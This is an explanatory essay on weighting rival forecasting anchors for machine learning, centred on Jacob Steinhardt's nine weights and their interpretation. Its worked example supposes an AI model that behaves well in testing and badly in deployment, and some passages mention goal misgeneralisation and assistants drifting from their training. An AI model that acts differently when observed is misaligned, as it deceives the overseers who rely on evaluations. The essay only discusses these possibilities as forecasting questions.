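# Giving numerical weights to rival anchors when forecasting machine learning

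## What is a forecasting anchor, and what does its weight mean?

A forecasting anchor is a class of things, or a way of reasoning, that a forecaster considers similar enough to some future thing to base predictions on. To predict how future machine learning (ML) systems will behave, forecasters can extrapolate from today's systems, or reason from humans, evolution, ecosystems and economies, or an imaginary machine that pursues its goal perfectly. These anchors often lead to different predictions, so anyone who takes more than one seriously has to decide how much to rely on each. A weight expresses that decision as a number. In January 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published nine anchors with a weight for each in a blog post called *Anchor Weights for ML*, and invited readers to post their own.

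### Forecasts and reference classes

Hernandez and Ding, in *Why Care About Forecasting?*, a text for a Berkeley course, define forecasting as estimating the probability that a well-defined outcome will occur by some date. When one of them joined the video-streaming company Twitch in 2011, he or she gave it a 10% chance of being worth a billion dollars within five years. "AI will be disruptive" is not a forecast, because nobody could later establish whether it had come true. A long run of probabilities is easier to grade than a single one. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their assigned probabilities imply, so that those given a 90% chance happen nine times out of ten.

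One common source of such probabilities is a reference class, meaning a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster counts in order to estimate the chance of a new one. Steinhardt's chapter for the same course, *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, works through an example from November 2021: would Joe Biden still be president on November 1, 2024? Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, so one can leave out the five presidents who departed sooner than that, and 49 out of 53 gives 92%. Or one can forget about presidents and look up 78-year-olds in an actuarial table, where a death rate of about 5.1% a year implies an 85% chance of surviving the term. (Biden did serve it out, but one outcome can't separate three numbers this close together.)

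A poorly chosen class can distort a forecast. Steinhardt's example is an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. It placed him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", which assumed the answer. Since no such candidate had ever won, it started from zero and adjusted upward for Trump's strong polls. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on how many classes one case can belong to, shows that a class can also be too narrow to give an answer. When estimating one dictator's life expectancy, the best-matching class is dictators of small nuclear powers who know how Gaddafi ended after renouncing a nuclear programme, and it has no other members. Steinhardt advises using the simplest classes available, or averaging over many ways of drawing the class so that no single choice dominates.

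The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called forecasting by counting similar cases the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case itself the inside view. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman illustrates the two with a team that was writing a school textbook in Israel in the 1970s. After a year's work, the members privately estimated how long the draft would take, and every answer fell between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had given a similar estimate, about comparable teams elsewhere. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The book took another eight years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that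 the inside view tends to produce overly optimistic forecasts because it bases predictions on plans and scenarios.

A strict outside view of future AI is hard to get because none of the systems exists yet. According to Steinhardt's *Course Overview*, forecasters normally have at most ten data points, often only loosely analogous, where a statistician would want thirty or more closely related ones, and they fill the gaps with trained intuition. Anchors can rest on even less data. *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022), which introduced the idea, describes anchors as reference classes broadly analogous to future ML systems, but its list also includes perfect optimizers, which have never existed and so have no past behavior to count. An anchor can therefore be an analogy or a chain of argument, and the probability a forecaster draws from it is usually a judgment rather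 than a frequency.

An anchor in Steinhardt's sense is a starting point that someone has chosen for its relevance. The word is also associated with a bias that Tversky and Kahneman (1974) named anchoring, in which people start from some initial value and adjust too little, even when the value is arbitrary. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Steinhardt's course lists anchoring among the biases that students should learn to combat. A forecaster who starts from a single anchor, even a sensible one, and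 then corrects for what it leaves out will probably correct too little. Working out a separate answer from each anchor before averaging gives some protection against this.

### Why one anchor may not be enough

*More Is Different for AI*, the series of posts from which the weights grew, mainly argues against predicting future ML systems only by measuring current ones and extending the trend. The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that changes in quantity can produce differences in kind. Uranium, for example, produces a nuclear reaction only when a large amount is densely packed. Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, calls such changes emergence and finds them throughout the history of machine learning. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without being trained specifically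 to translate. Its score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, rose from about 5 to about 25 between versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In another case, called "grokking", small networks learned their training problems perfectly within 1,000 steps but failed on nearly all new ones, then became almost perfect on those too by a million steps.

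Someone extrapolating from the smaller model or the shorter training run would have missed both. Steinhardt adds that the breaks seem to be becoming more frequent. He dates his four main examples to about 1995, about 2015, 2020 and 2021. If so, extrapolating this trend predicts more frequent breaks in other trends, which is a reason to trust extrapolation less. But four examples he chose himself are weak evidence of an acceleration, and he concedes that selection and recency have probably shaped the list.

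A more serious challenge is that the choice of metric can create the appearance of a jump. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that many sudden gains came from metrics that were especially harsh on small models, and disappeared under fairer ones. For example, a model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. If it gets each digit right 90% of the time, it will get the whole answer right about a third of the time. A metric that counts only complete answers can therefore make steady improvement look sudden.

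This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Steinhardt reserves the term "phase transition" for sharp changes and counts gradual ones as emergence too, so smoothness alone doesn't refute him. And someone using a calculator cares whether the whole answer is right. The finding does show that a forecaster who measures the right quantity may see a new ability coming, which is a point in favour of the current-ML anchor. "Emergence" also has a stricter meaning in complexity science. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes it as the appearance of higher-level properties that a simpler theory, with far fewer variables, can capture, so a surprising test score would not be enough to show it.

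If trends can miss things, a forecaster needs other places to look. The main candidates are these:

- The current-ML anchor extends what today's systems do. It has the most data behind it, and its weak spot is whatever has not appeared yet.
- The human anchor looks for things that people do well and machines do badly, and assumes that later systems will catch up. The risk is anthropomorphism, which Steinhardt thinks has a mixed record at best.
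- Evolution is the one process known to have produced human-level intelligence. It selected for inclusive genetic fitness (the spread of one's genes, including the copies in relatives), yet people pursue many other things, and some researchers expect training to produce similar mismatches in AI. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a doubter, has the doubter complain that this is only an analogy to an unrelated field, and no evidence about AI.
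- The complex-systems anchor compares AI with systems of many interacting parts, such as ecosystems, economies, organizations and brains. Steinhardt thinks most people overlook it.
- The thought-experiment anchor reasons from stated assumptions, above all by asking what a perfect optimizer would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which turns the whole planet into paperclip factories because someone asked it for paperclips, is the famous product. This anchor ignores most of what researchers know about real neural networks.

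### A weighted average with two anchors

Suppose a forecaster is asked whether, by the end of 2028, a leading AI company will withdraw a model because it behaved well in testing but badly in use. The forecaster estimates a 10% chance when reasoning from current ML systems and 40% when reasoning from a perfect optimizer. The second estimate is higher because a machine with goals of its own would have a motive to behave well during testing. The forecaster relies twice as much on current systems, so they get a weight of 2 and the perfect optimizer gets a weight of 1.

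To use the weights, the forecaster first turns them into shares. A share is a weight divided by the sum of all the weights, so the shares here are 2/3 and 1/3 and add up to 1. Only the ratio matters, and weights of 200 and 100 would give the same shares. The forecast is each probability times its share, added together:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 10\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 40\% = 20\%$$

This is the simplest way to combine probabilities, though others give somewhat different results. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much less clear what the 2/3 measures, and at least three interpretations are possible.

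### Probability, reliability or attention

A weight could express the probability that an anchor is the right model. The forecaster would then be giving a two-in-three chance that future systems will behave like extensions of today's, and a one-in-three chance that they will behave like perfect optimizers. The 20% would follow from the laws of probability, as would a rule for updating the weights. If a company does withdraw such a model, the forecaster applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that its anchor gave to the event and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The optimizer anchor's weight rises from 1/3 to 2/3. If 2028 ends without a withdrawal, the current ML anchor's weight rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

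Updating the weights by Bayes' rule relies on the strong assumption that exactly one of the anchors is right, so they must be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. The anchors for AI don't seem to meet either condition. Brains, economies and organizations are all complex systems, so "humans are the right model" and "complex systems are the right model" could both be true. A future system might also resemble current ones in how it makes mistakes and an optimizer in how it uses resources, or it might resemble neither. Given enough outcomes, Bayes' rule will still usually push nearly all the weight onto whichever anchor fits least badly.

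Alternatively, a weight could measure how reliable an anchor's predictions are. Two anchors can both be reliable, just as two thermometers can, so a forecaster can average them without deciding which one is true. Research on combining expert opinions has long used such averages, called "linear opinion pools", without agreeing on what the weights mean. Genest and McConway review several proposals in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (1990). Philosophers have mostly treated the weight as something like trust in a source, taken as given rather than derived from beliefs. In *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (2024), Jan-Willem Romeijn finds this odd, because pooling is about beliefs and one would expect trust to come down to beliefs as well. He connects the weight to, roughly, the probability that a juror votes for the truth in Condorcet's jury theorem,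 a classic result about majority votes. For anchors, this suggests basing the weight on how often an anchor's predictions come out right, which a forecaster can try to estimate.

Treating weights as measures of reliability suits a list like Steinhardt's much better, because the anchors don't have to exclude one another. With a track record, a forecaster can calculate the weights, for instance by inverse-variance weighting, which gives more weight to estimates with smaller typical errors. Without one, the weight is a guess about future accuracy. Reliability also varies with the question. One reader of Steinhardt's post found it hard to supply any weights in the abstract, because future systems will probably be like humans in some respects and unlike them in others. Steinhardt, who had already said that the weights he would really use depend on the question, replied that people disagree strongly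 even about the general list, often without saying so, and that giving numbers quickly reveals this. That is a reasonable case for using numbers to start a debate, but it gives less reason to put them into a formula.

A weight could also represent how much attention an anchor's hypotheses deserve. A research team with nine hours and weights of 2 and 1 would spend six hours on possibilities suggested by current systems and three on those suggested by the perfect optimizer. These weights don't imply anything about the probability of a withdrawal, so multiplying them by probabilities would be a mistake. After its three hours, the team might put the optimizer's scenario at 1% or at 60%. Attention should depend on stakes as well as likelihood, since an improbable disaster can merit more hours than a probable nuisance. An anchor may therefore deserve a large weight because it suggests dangers that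 nobody would otherwise have looked for, even if most of them turn out to be false alarms.

Steinhardt doesn't say which of these he means. He seems to mean reliability when he appeals to successful forecasters, who average over many worldviews, and when he advises giving more weight to anchors that better match the thing being predicted. But he also writes that he gives "serious consideration" to hypotheses from any of his three main anchors, which is about attention. If he can't firmly rule out such a hypothesis after an hour's thought, he sees at least a 30% chance that the other two anchors will eventually support it. He can't have derived the 30% from the weights, because it is the same for all three anchors, while the largest weight is twice the smallest.

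## What weights did Jacob Steinhardt give, and why?

The nine weights on Steinhardt's list add up to 10.7, which gives these shares:

| Anchor | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current ML | 4 | 37.4% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28.0% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 18.7% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 4.7% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 3.7% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 2.8% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 1.9% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 1.9% |
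| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 0.9% |

The top three of the nine anchors have 84% of the total weight. Steinhardt calls the weights rough and doesn't describe any calculation behind them. The small weights are especially hard to tell apart. Lowering the economy's weight from 0.4 to 0.3 would make it equal to the weight for humans and change the economy's share of the total by less than one percentage point. In an earlier post, Steinhardt described evolution and the economy as powerful, distributed optimization processes, which explains why both are on the list but not why evolution gets 0.5 and the economy 0.4.

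### Reasons for the weights

Steinhardt justifies his weights partly by appealing to successful forecasters, who average over many worldviews. He gives no evidence for this, though there is a good deal of research on averaging. The appeal is a reason to give several anchors some weight, but it doesn't help in choosing between 4:3:2 and 1:1:1. To justify unequal weights, he adds that anchors deserve more weight the better they match future ML systems. He gives much more argument for some of these matches than for others.

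As a general rule, Steinhardt gives broad classes far more weight than single examples. He counts current ML, complex systems and thought experiments as broad classes, and humans as a single example. In a comment on his earlier post, he explains that humans provide a forecaster with only one data point, while complex systems provide many. The one exception is non-human animals, a broad class that he gives only 0.1, partly because they are hard to study and partly because he expects future systems to be more capable than humans.

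The rule fits the table poorly. There are millions of corporations, and biological systems range from single cells to rainforests, yet each of these anchors gets 0.2. Most likely, Steinhardt counts organizations and biological systems as complex systems, so most of their influence is included in the 3 he gives that anchor. In that case, the 0.2 for corporations is only an addition to that weight, and it greatly understates how much he would learn from them. Thought experiments, which have no past cases to count, are also broad in a different way from the other two. Steinhardt calls them a "generator for anchors", meaning that each new set of assumptions gives a new starting point. They should therefore produce many ideas, though not necessarily correct ones.

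In the same comment, Steinhardt gives a second reason for the low weight on humans. He guesses that people overweight humans by default, because their intuitions about intelligent agents already draw heavily on human behavior, and that they have to make an effort to consider anything else. If so, the 0.3 is partly a correction for a bias, and it would be a mistake to copy it into a formula. A forecaster might give humans a low number while thinking the anchor quite reliable, because it will influence the forecast anyway.

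Steinhardt expects to disagree with others most about complex systems, which he gives a weight of 3. He notes that emergence, a concept from complex systems theory, has been useful for understanding recent ML, and he thinks the field is neglected relative to its relevance. Neglect is a reason to study the field more, but it doesn't make the field's predictions more reliable. His case would be much stronger with an example of a forecast about AI that was based on ecosystems or economies and came true, but he gives none. The 3 is plausible as a guide to where researchers should spend their time, but mostly unsupported as a claim that complex systems are three-quarters as reliable as current ML.

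### Why 2:1 and not 5:1

Steinhardt's longest argument is about current ML and thought experiments. He gives current ML twice as much weight as thought experiments, and thinks the reverse would also be defensible. He says many people implicitly use a ratio of about 5:1 or 1:5, or an even more extreme one. He considers neither ratio defensible and invites anyone who disagrees to write up their case.

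Steinhardt argued against a 5:1 weighting in favor of current ML in two posts from January 2022. In the first, he argued that changes in quantity can lead to unexpected changes in kind, so extrapolation can miss important developments. In the second, he argued that thought experiments can catch some of them. He particularly likes one about in-context learning, in which a model learns from the material in front of it while it works. Models otherwise learn by gradient descent, a training procedure that adjusts their parameters in many small steps. If digital assistants come to run for long periods and do most of their learning in context, training might have less control over how they behave, and whatever drives they happen to have might matter more. The shift could also be sudden, because in-context learning is faster than gradient descent.

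A forecaster would be unlikely to reach this conclusion by extending a trend, since it says the process behind the trend becomes less important. That makes it a good example of what thought experiments can add. It's much weaker evidence that they predict real developments, because in 2022 it was a conjecture about systems that didn't exist yet.

Most of the case against 1:5 also comes from the second post. Reasoning from a perfect optimizer leaves out facts about neural networks that Steinhardt thinks matter for making AI safe: they often generalize in natural ways, researchers can look inside them, and their training proceeds smoothly. He thinks people who focus on optimizers underrate these facts and so are too pessimistic. He also thinks thought experiments tend to be wrong in their details. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time, whereas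 he expects many systems with a continuous range of capabilities. In more recent ones, an AI has distinct "goals" and "objectives", and he doubts that these will correspond closely to real ML systems.

All of this supports using both anchors, but it doesn't show that the limit is 5:1 rather than, say, 3:1 or 10:1. In the earlier example of a company withdrawing a model, current ML gave 10% and the perfect optimizer gave 40%. A ratio of 5:1 gives a forecast of 15%, 2:1 gives 20%, 1:2 gives 30% and 1:5 gives 35%. The forecasts from the two ratios Steinhardt accepts, 2:1 and 1:2, are ten points apart, while the forecasts from 2:1 and the 5:1 he rejects are only five points apart. It's odd to call the larger difference reasonable and the smaller one indefensible.

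Inverse-variance weighting can also produce the 5:1 ratio. Suppose someone's estimates from thought experiments typically miss by 2.2 times as much as their estimates from current ML, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The weights are then about 5:1 in favor of current ML, because 2.2 squared is about 5. (For 2:1, the errors would need to be about 1.4 times as large.) A factor of 2.2 seems plausible given what Steinhardt says about thought experiments and details. If weights measure reliability, 5:1 looks defensible for many questions.

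The claim holds up better if the weights describe how much attention each anchor gets. Steinhardt objects that people put "almost all" of their weight on one anchor, and someone who does that will rarely work through the other carefully enough to learn whether it is useful. On this reading, 5:1 is shorthand for neglecting one anchor rather than a precise limit.

### The 30% rule

Steinhardt's 30% rule is also about neglect. He thinks a hypothesis that comes from one main anchor and survives an hour's thought has at least a 30% chance of eventually getting support from both of the others. For instance, the idea about in-context learning came from a thought experiment. Current ML would support it if experiments showed that long-running assistants drift away from their trained behavior. Complex systems might support it if studies of organizations found that people who learn mostly on the job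 drift away from their official training.

Thirty percent is a stronger claim than it looks, because the hypothesis needs support from both of the other anchors. If the two kinds of support were independent, each would need a probability of about 55%, since 0.55 × 0.55 is roughly 0.30. If they always occurred together, each would need only 30%. The rule therefore implies that a hypothesis that survives the hour has a good chance, presumably between 30% and 55%, of support from each anchor.

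The rule also causes trouble when many rival hypotheses survive. Four mutually exclusive hypotheses can't each have a 30% chance of being true, since that adds up to 120%. The rule doesn't strictly contradict this, because a hypothesis can gain support and still be false. But it's easy to invent incompatible scenarios about perfect optimizers, and a forecaster who can't rule out ten of them should probably conclude that an hour was too short rather than give each a 30% chance.

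Steinhardt doesn't report any count of past hypotheses behind the 30%. As he states the rule, no result could refute it, because "eventually" has no deadline. One way to test it would be the following:

- Researchers record every hypothesis before its hour begins, so that they can't later remember only the successes.
- For each survivor, they write down what would count as support from each of the other two anchors, and set a deadline of perhaps five years.
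- At the deadline, judges who don't know where a hypothesis came from decide whether it has that support.
- The judges also assess the hypotheses that the researchers had ruled out. If these do just as well, the hour of thought was useless.

Twenty survivors would be enough to learn something. If the true rate were 30%, about six of them should succeed, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 3.5%. If their outcomes were correlated, they would provide less information, so a real test might need more of them. The researchers should also report the results for each anchor separately. If half of the ideas from current ML succeeded but only a tenth of the ideas from thought experiments did, the average could still be 30%, even though the rule was badly wrong about thought experiments.

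### Do weights mean anything without a question?

The reader who found it hard to give weights in the abstract also suspected that trying might do harm. The reader compared it to asking people to rate how pro-Israel they are from 1 to 10, which might make them "actively stupider" about factual questions concerning Israel. The comparison comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 Slate Star Codex essay *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments*.

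Alexander observes that people readily say whether they are pro-Israel or pro-Palestine, although this isn't a question of fact, morality or policy. It covers many separate questions, such as who should control the Temple Mount and whether Palestinians have a right to return to land taken in 1948. Each deserves its own answer, but Alexander suspects that one general attitude explains much of the variation in what people say about all of them. He cites an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's team hypnotized people to feel disgust at the word "often", and the people then came up with elaborate arguments against policies whose descriptions contained it. Alexander recommends sticking to precise questions, such as whether Buddhist meditation helps with anxiety disorders, and keeping them as separate as possible from any general feeling about religion.

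Steinhardt links thought experiments with an approach to AI that he calls "Philosophy", so the weight someone gives this anchor could easily double as a statement about which camp they belong to. The same could happen with humans as an anchor, as an exchange in the comments on his earlier post shows. One reader declared that the view of AI as human-like had "absolutely trounced" the opposing view at predicting what AI would be like, and another disagreed. Over several long replies, they broke the argument into narrower questions about curiosity, social instincts and the goals an AI might adopt, and turned out to agree on many of them. One of them then noticed that they associated the word "anthropomorphism" with different things. One thought of people who naively expect an AI to work out for itself that hurting others is wrong, while the other thought of humans who pursue power single-mindedly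 and expected that AIs might do the same. If they had started by giving humans a weight, their numbers would probably have been far apart, and much of the gap would have come from these associations.

Still, there is little evidence that stating a general weight makes anyone's forecasts worse. The examples on Slate Star Codex are mostly about politics, where people have strong loyalties, and hypnosis is very different from filling in a table. Researchers could test the effect by asking half of a group of forecasters to give general weights before answering specific questions, then comparing the accuracy of the two halves.

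Steinhardt replies that giving numbers quickly reveals hidden disagreements, but he concedes part of the objection by agreeing that it's better to get down to concrete disagreements. He expects some of these to be large, and thinks some people would give almost no weight to current ML, or far more to humans.

### The weights on three specific questions

This exchange is easier to judge with actual questions. The first three rows of the table below give illustrative shares that a sensible forecaster might assign to the three main anchors alone.

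| Question | Current ML | Complex systems | Thought experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the best model score on a certain coding benchmark next year? | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| What new kind of serious failure will AI systems show by 2030? | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| How will ten thousand AI agents behave when they trade and share work? | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Average of the three questions | 50% | 28% | 22% |
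| Steinhardt's 4:3:2 | 44% | 33% | 22% |

For the benchmark, a forecaster has a series of past scores to extend. Imagining a perfect optimizer doesn't help them choose between a score of 60 and a score of 75. Even someone who takes emergence seriously would mostly widen the range around the trend. The weights here favor current ML over thought experiments by 18:1, far beyond what Steinhardt calls indefensible. He would probably not object, though, because he says the weights he would use depend on the question.

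Nobody has data yet on a new kind of failure. A forecaster can get some idea of how soon to expect one from the rate at which new kinds have appeared, but past failures are much less useful for working out what it will be. That takes ideas about things that haven't happened, which is what thought experiments are best at producing.

Tests of one model at a time don't show what happens when ten thousand agents interact. Bank runs, market crashes and collapsing fisheries are at least examples of what can happen when many parts respond to one another. For forecasting how so many agents will behave, the economy and corporations might be the most useful anchors, though Steinhardt gives them less than 6% of the total weight combined. These weights should also change over time. Experiments on groups of AI agents count as current ML, so that anchor deserves more weight as researchers run more of them.

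The averages come out close to Steinhardt's 4:3:2. This is partly luck, since other questions or other reasonable shares would give different averages, but it shows that a general list of weights could be an average over the questions a forecaster cares about. Such a list would be meaningful if the forecaster said which questions those were, though it would be a poor guide to any one of them.

Suppose the trend implies a 70% chance that the benchmark score will pass some threshold, and the other two anchors give no information, so the forecaster puts each at 50%. The shares in the first row then give a forecast of 68%. Weights of 4:3:2 give 59%, because more than half of the weight is on the two uninformative anchors.

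Two people whose general ratios of current ML to thought experiments are 5:1 and 1:5 would probably both extend the trend on the benchmark, so they would mostly agree there. They would probably still disagree about the new kind of failure, and could then argue about whether past thought experiments have been good enough to justify a large weight. As Steinhardt says, they would quickly discover that they disagree by comparing their general numbers, but his critic is right that they would need a specific question to find out what they disagree about.

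### The case for publishing numbers

Stating weights openly is useful even if they are rough. Someone who relies "mainly" on current ML might mean 55% or 95%, and two people could both use the word without noticing the difference. A published weight also lets readers substitute their own and see what changes, and it is easier to criticize. If Steinhardt had written only that he prefers broad classes to single examples, nobody could have pointed out that his weights for corporations and biological systems don't fit that preference.

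The main drawback of numerical weights is that they look more precise than they are. A reader who sees 0.4 beside 0.3 may think someone has compared the economy with humans and found a small difference, when the numbers may reflect only a passing impression. Publishing one list first can also bias later lists, because people who have just seen 4:3:2 tend to adjust too little from it. A group can better gauge how much its members disagree if they write down their weights privately before seeing anyone else's, as Kahneman's textbook team did with its estimates.

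Few people seem to have responded to Steinhardt's invitation to post rival weights. The comments on the LessWrong forum contain the objection and his reply but no other list, and no other published set of weights for these nine anchors has turned up. The nearest equivalent is from 2020, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra weighted several anchors taken from biology for the narrower purpose of estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

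## Which anchors belong on the list, and what if they overlap?

Steinhardt sorted his evidence into nine anchors, but someone else could sort it into four or forty. Because each anchor gets its own weight, regrouping the evidence can change the weights and sometimes the forecast. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, outcomes differ from class to class, and the data don't show which class to use.

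### One case in many classes

The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures can be true, but they support opposite decisions for John Smith, an Englishman with consumption who is deciding whether to go there. A count of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira would help, but Smith also has an age, a job and a family history, and each detail puts him in a smaller class with its own rate. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule doesn't always identify a single class, because there may be good statistics on Englishmen of fifty and on consumptives whose parents had the disease, but none on people who are both.

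Philosophers usually treated this as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival theories also have it. The classical theory, for example, divides the number of favorable possibilities by the number of equally possible ones, so the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. The chance of drawing a red ball is one in two if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", and one in three if they are "red", "blue" and "green". Some theories avoid the problem by letting people hold any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another. Hájek objects that these theories don't explain why anyone should act on such beliefs.

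Hájek thinks probabilities are always conditional on something, so Smith has one chance as an Englishman and another as a consumptive, and neither is his "real" chance. He concedes that this account of what probabilities are doesn't settle how to use them, so Smith still has to decide which chance to act on. A forecaster with several anchors is in the same position. They can correctly say "10% if I reason from current ML, 40% if I reason from a perfect optimizer", but they still have to decide how to act on those numbers. Giving the anchors weights is an attempt to solve this problem by acting on some of each.

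The problem of choosing anchors remains even if the weights are only opinions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about probabilities in individual cases. It argues that even if these are credences (degrees of belief) and not physical tendencies, people still have to work out which objective facts should constrain them, and that this was always the hard part.

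The choice of reference class can change a forecast a great deal even when the records are good. In *Lecture 9*, Steinhardt (2022) looked beyond the United States for more data on whether Joe Biden would complete his term. Eight American presidents have died in office since 1789, or 3.4% a year. The rate for British and French leaders since 1800 is about 1.8% a year. Over a four-year term, these rates imply roughly a 13% and a 7% chance of death, respectively. Since 1970, only one leader has died in office across the United States, Canada, Britain and France, and that was in France. Pooling the four countries over that period gives about 2% for a term. A forecaster could defend any of these three estimates, and the largest is more than six times the smallest.

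### Merging and splitting anchors

Steinhardt says that complex systems cover most of the other anchors, since they include biological systems, brains, organizations, economies and ecosystems. *Anchor Weights for ML* nevertheless lists several of these separately. Moving the economy (0.4), humans (0.3), corporations (0.2) and biological systems (0.2) into complex systems would raise the weight of complex systems from 3 to 4.1, above current ML at 4. Adding non-human animals would raise it to 4.2. One could also add current ML, since a neural network consists of many simple parts that interact. Complex systems would then have 8.2 of the total 10.7, or 77%.

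Merging anchors in this way shouldn't change a forecast, as long as the merged anchor's probability is the weighted average of the probabilities from its parts. But it does change the ranking. Steinhardt relies most on current ML only if we divide up the evidence as he did, so it would be a mistake to read much into which anchor comes first.

Splitting is more dangerous, because people tend to judge each item on a list separately. In the earlier example about a company withdrawing a model, current ML had a weight of 2 and gave 10%, while the perfect optimizer had a weight of 1 and gave 40%, for a forecast of 20%. Suppose the forecaster replaces the perfect optimizer with three thought experiments about slightly different optimizers. Each gives 40%, and each seems about half as reliable as current ML, so each gets a weight of 1. The forecast rises to 28%, although the forecaster has learned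 nothing. If the forecaster had instead split current ML into language models, image models and robots, each with a weight of 2 and a probability of 10%, the forecast would have fallen from 20% to about 14%.

Thought experiments are the easiest anchor to split, since Steinhardt himself calls them a generator of anchors. Someone with a free afternoon can invent ten. The simplest safeguard is to divide the original weight among the new entries, so that three thought experiments together still have a weight of 1. This goes too far if one of them really does add something. Steinhardt's thought experiment about assistants that learn mostly while they work doesn't assume a perfect optimizer, so it could be right even if everything people have inferred from perfect optimizers is wrong. A useful test is to ask whether finding a fatal flaw in one anchor would reduce confidence in another. If it would,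 the two share an assumption or a body of evidence and should share some of their weight too. (Formulas for combining estimates with correlated errors make this precise.)

Overlap also makes it easy to count evidence twice. Suppose a forecaster expects large groups of AI agents to panic together because bank depositors sometimes do. Bank runs are examples of how economies, corporations and complex systems behave. A forecaster who consults these three anchors in turn may think that three separate sources agree, when all three estimates come from the same few banking crises.

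Complex systems are especially prone to this because the class is so broad. Some ecosystems recover from shocks and others collapse, so a forecaster can find a precedent for almost any prediction. A weight of 3 on complex systems therefore means little until the forecaster says which systems they chose and why. In *Complex Systems Research as a Field and Its Relevance to AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant sees why people would group biology, economics, evolution, neuroscience and AI in a single field, but grants that talk of complex systems can be frustratingly vague. They would like to see people analyze a problem both as a complex system and in other ways, then compare the results, which would help forecasters too.

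Forecasters can limit the damage from overlapping anchors by assigning weights in two stages. They first divide the total among a few groups that draw on different evidence, such as experiments on ML systems, the study of human and animal minds, the study of societies and markets, and abstract argument. They then divide each group's weight among its members. With this method, adding a fifth thought experiment takes weight only from the other four. The groups are still somewhat arbitrary, so the exercise is worth repeating with a different grouping. If the two forecasts differ by ten points, the choice of grouping alone accounts for at least ten points of uncertainty.

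### Close cases or many cases

Steinhardt's preference for broad classes conflicts with Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. A narrow class contains cases more like the one at hand, but fewer of them. Suppose the true chance of some event is 30%. A forecaster with four perfectly matched cases will typically miss by about 23 percentage points through luck alone. With a hundred cases, the typical error from luck is less than five points. Even if the rate in that larger class is 15 points too high or too low for the case at hand, the typical total error is about 16 points, still less than with the four perfect matches. The larger class loses its advantage only when the mismatch exceeds about 22 points.

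Forecasters can count cases, but they can't measure the mismatch, at least before the event, so they have to argue about it. The dispute over using humans as an anchor is an example. The commenter who credited the human-like view of AI with better predictions held that an artificial system that thinks belongs in a class with humans and almost nothing else, so AI is the one subject where comparing a machine with people is justified. Those predictions were that brain-inspired methods, meaning deep learning, would succeed, that AI would need long training much as people need long educations, and that it would have many human-like limitations.

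Another commenter pointed to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a neural network confidently mislabel them. This suggests that networks process images very differently from brains. A third replied that the gap might be smaller than it looks. In experiments, people could guess better than chance how a network would label some images that look like pure noise, and one theory holds that networks are weak largely because they are far smaller than brains. The commenters didn't settle how similar networks and brains are, even on this fairly technical question about vision.

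Steinhardt's objection that humans are a single data point holds for some questions but not others. Humanity is one case if a forecaster wants to know what happens when a much more capable species appears. But if the question is how a learner's experiences shape what it comes to want, there are billions of people to study, with different upbringings and somewhat different brains. These cases are far from independent, since all people share a body plan, most of their genes and a childhood among other humans, but they still contain much more information than one case would.

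One example can settle whether something is possible. Humans prove that a physical system can learn a language, do mathematics and run a company, but they provide very little evidence about how often systems with those abilities would be honest. A forecaster might therefore rely heavily on the human anchor when estimating the limits of what machines could do, and much less when predicting how they will behave.

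### Human learning or evolution?

The choice between humans and evolution matters most for the AI safety question of whether an AI trained to pursue some goal will come to want that goal. Pessimists often cite evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness but produced people who use contraception. Critics of this comparison think forecasters should look at how individual people acquire their values during their lives.

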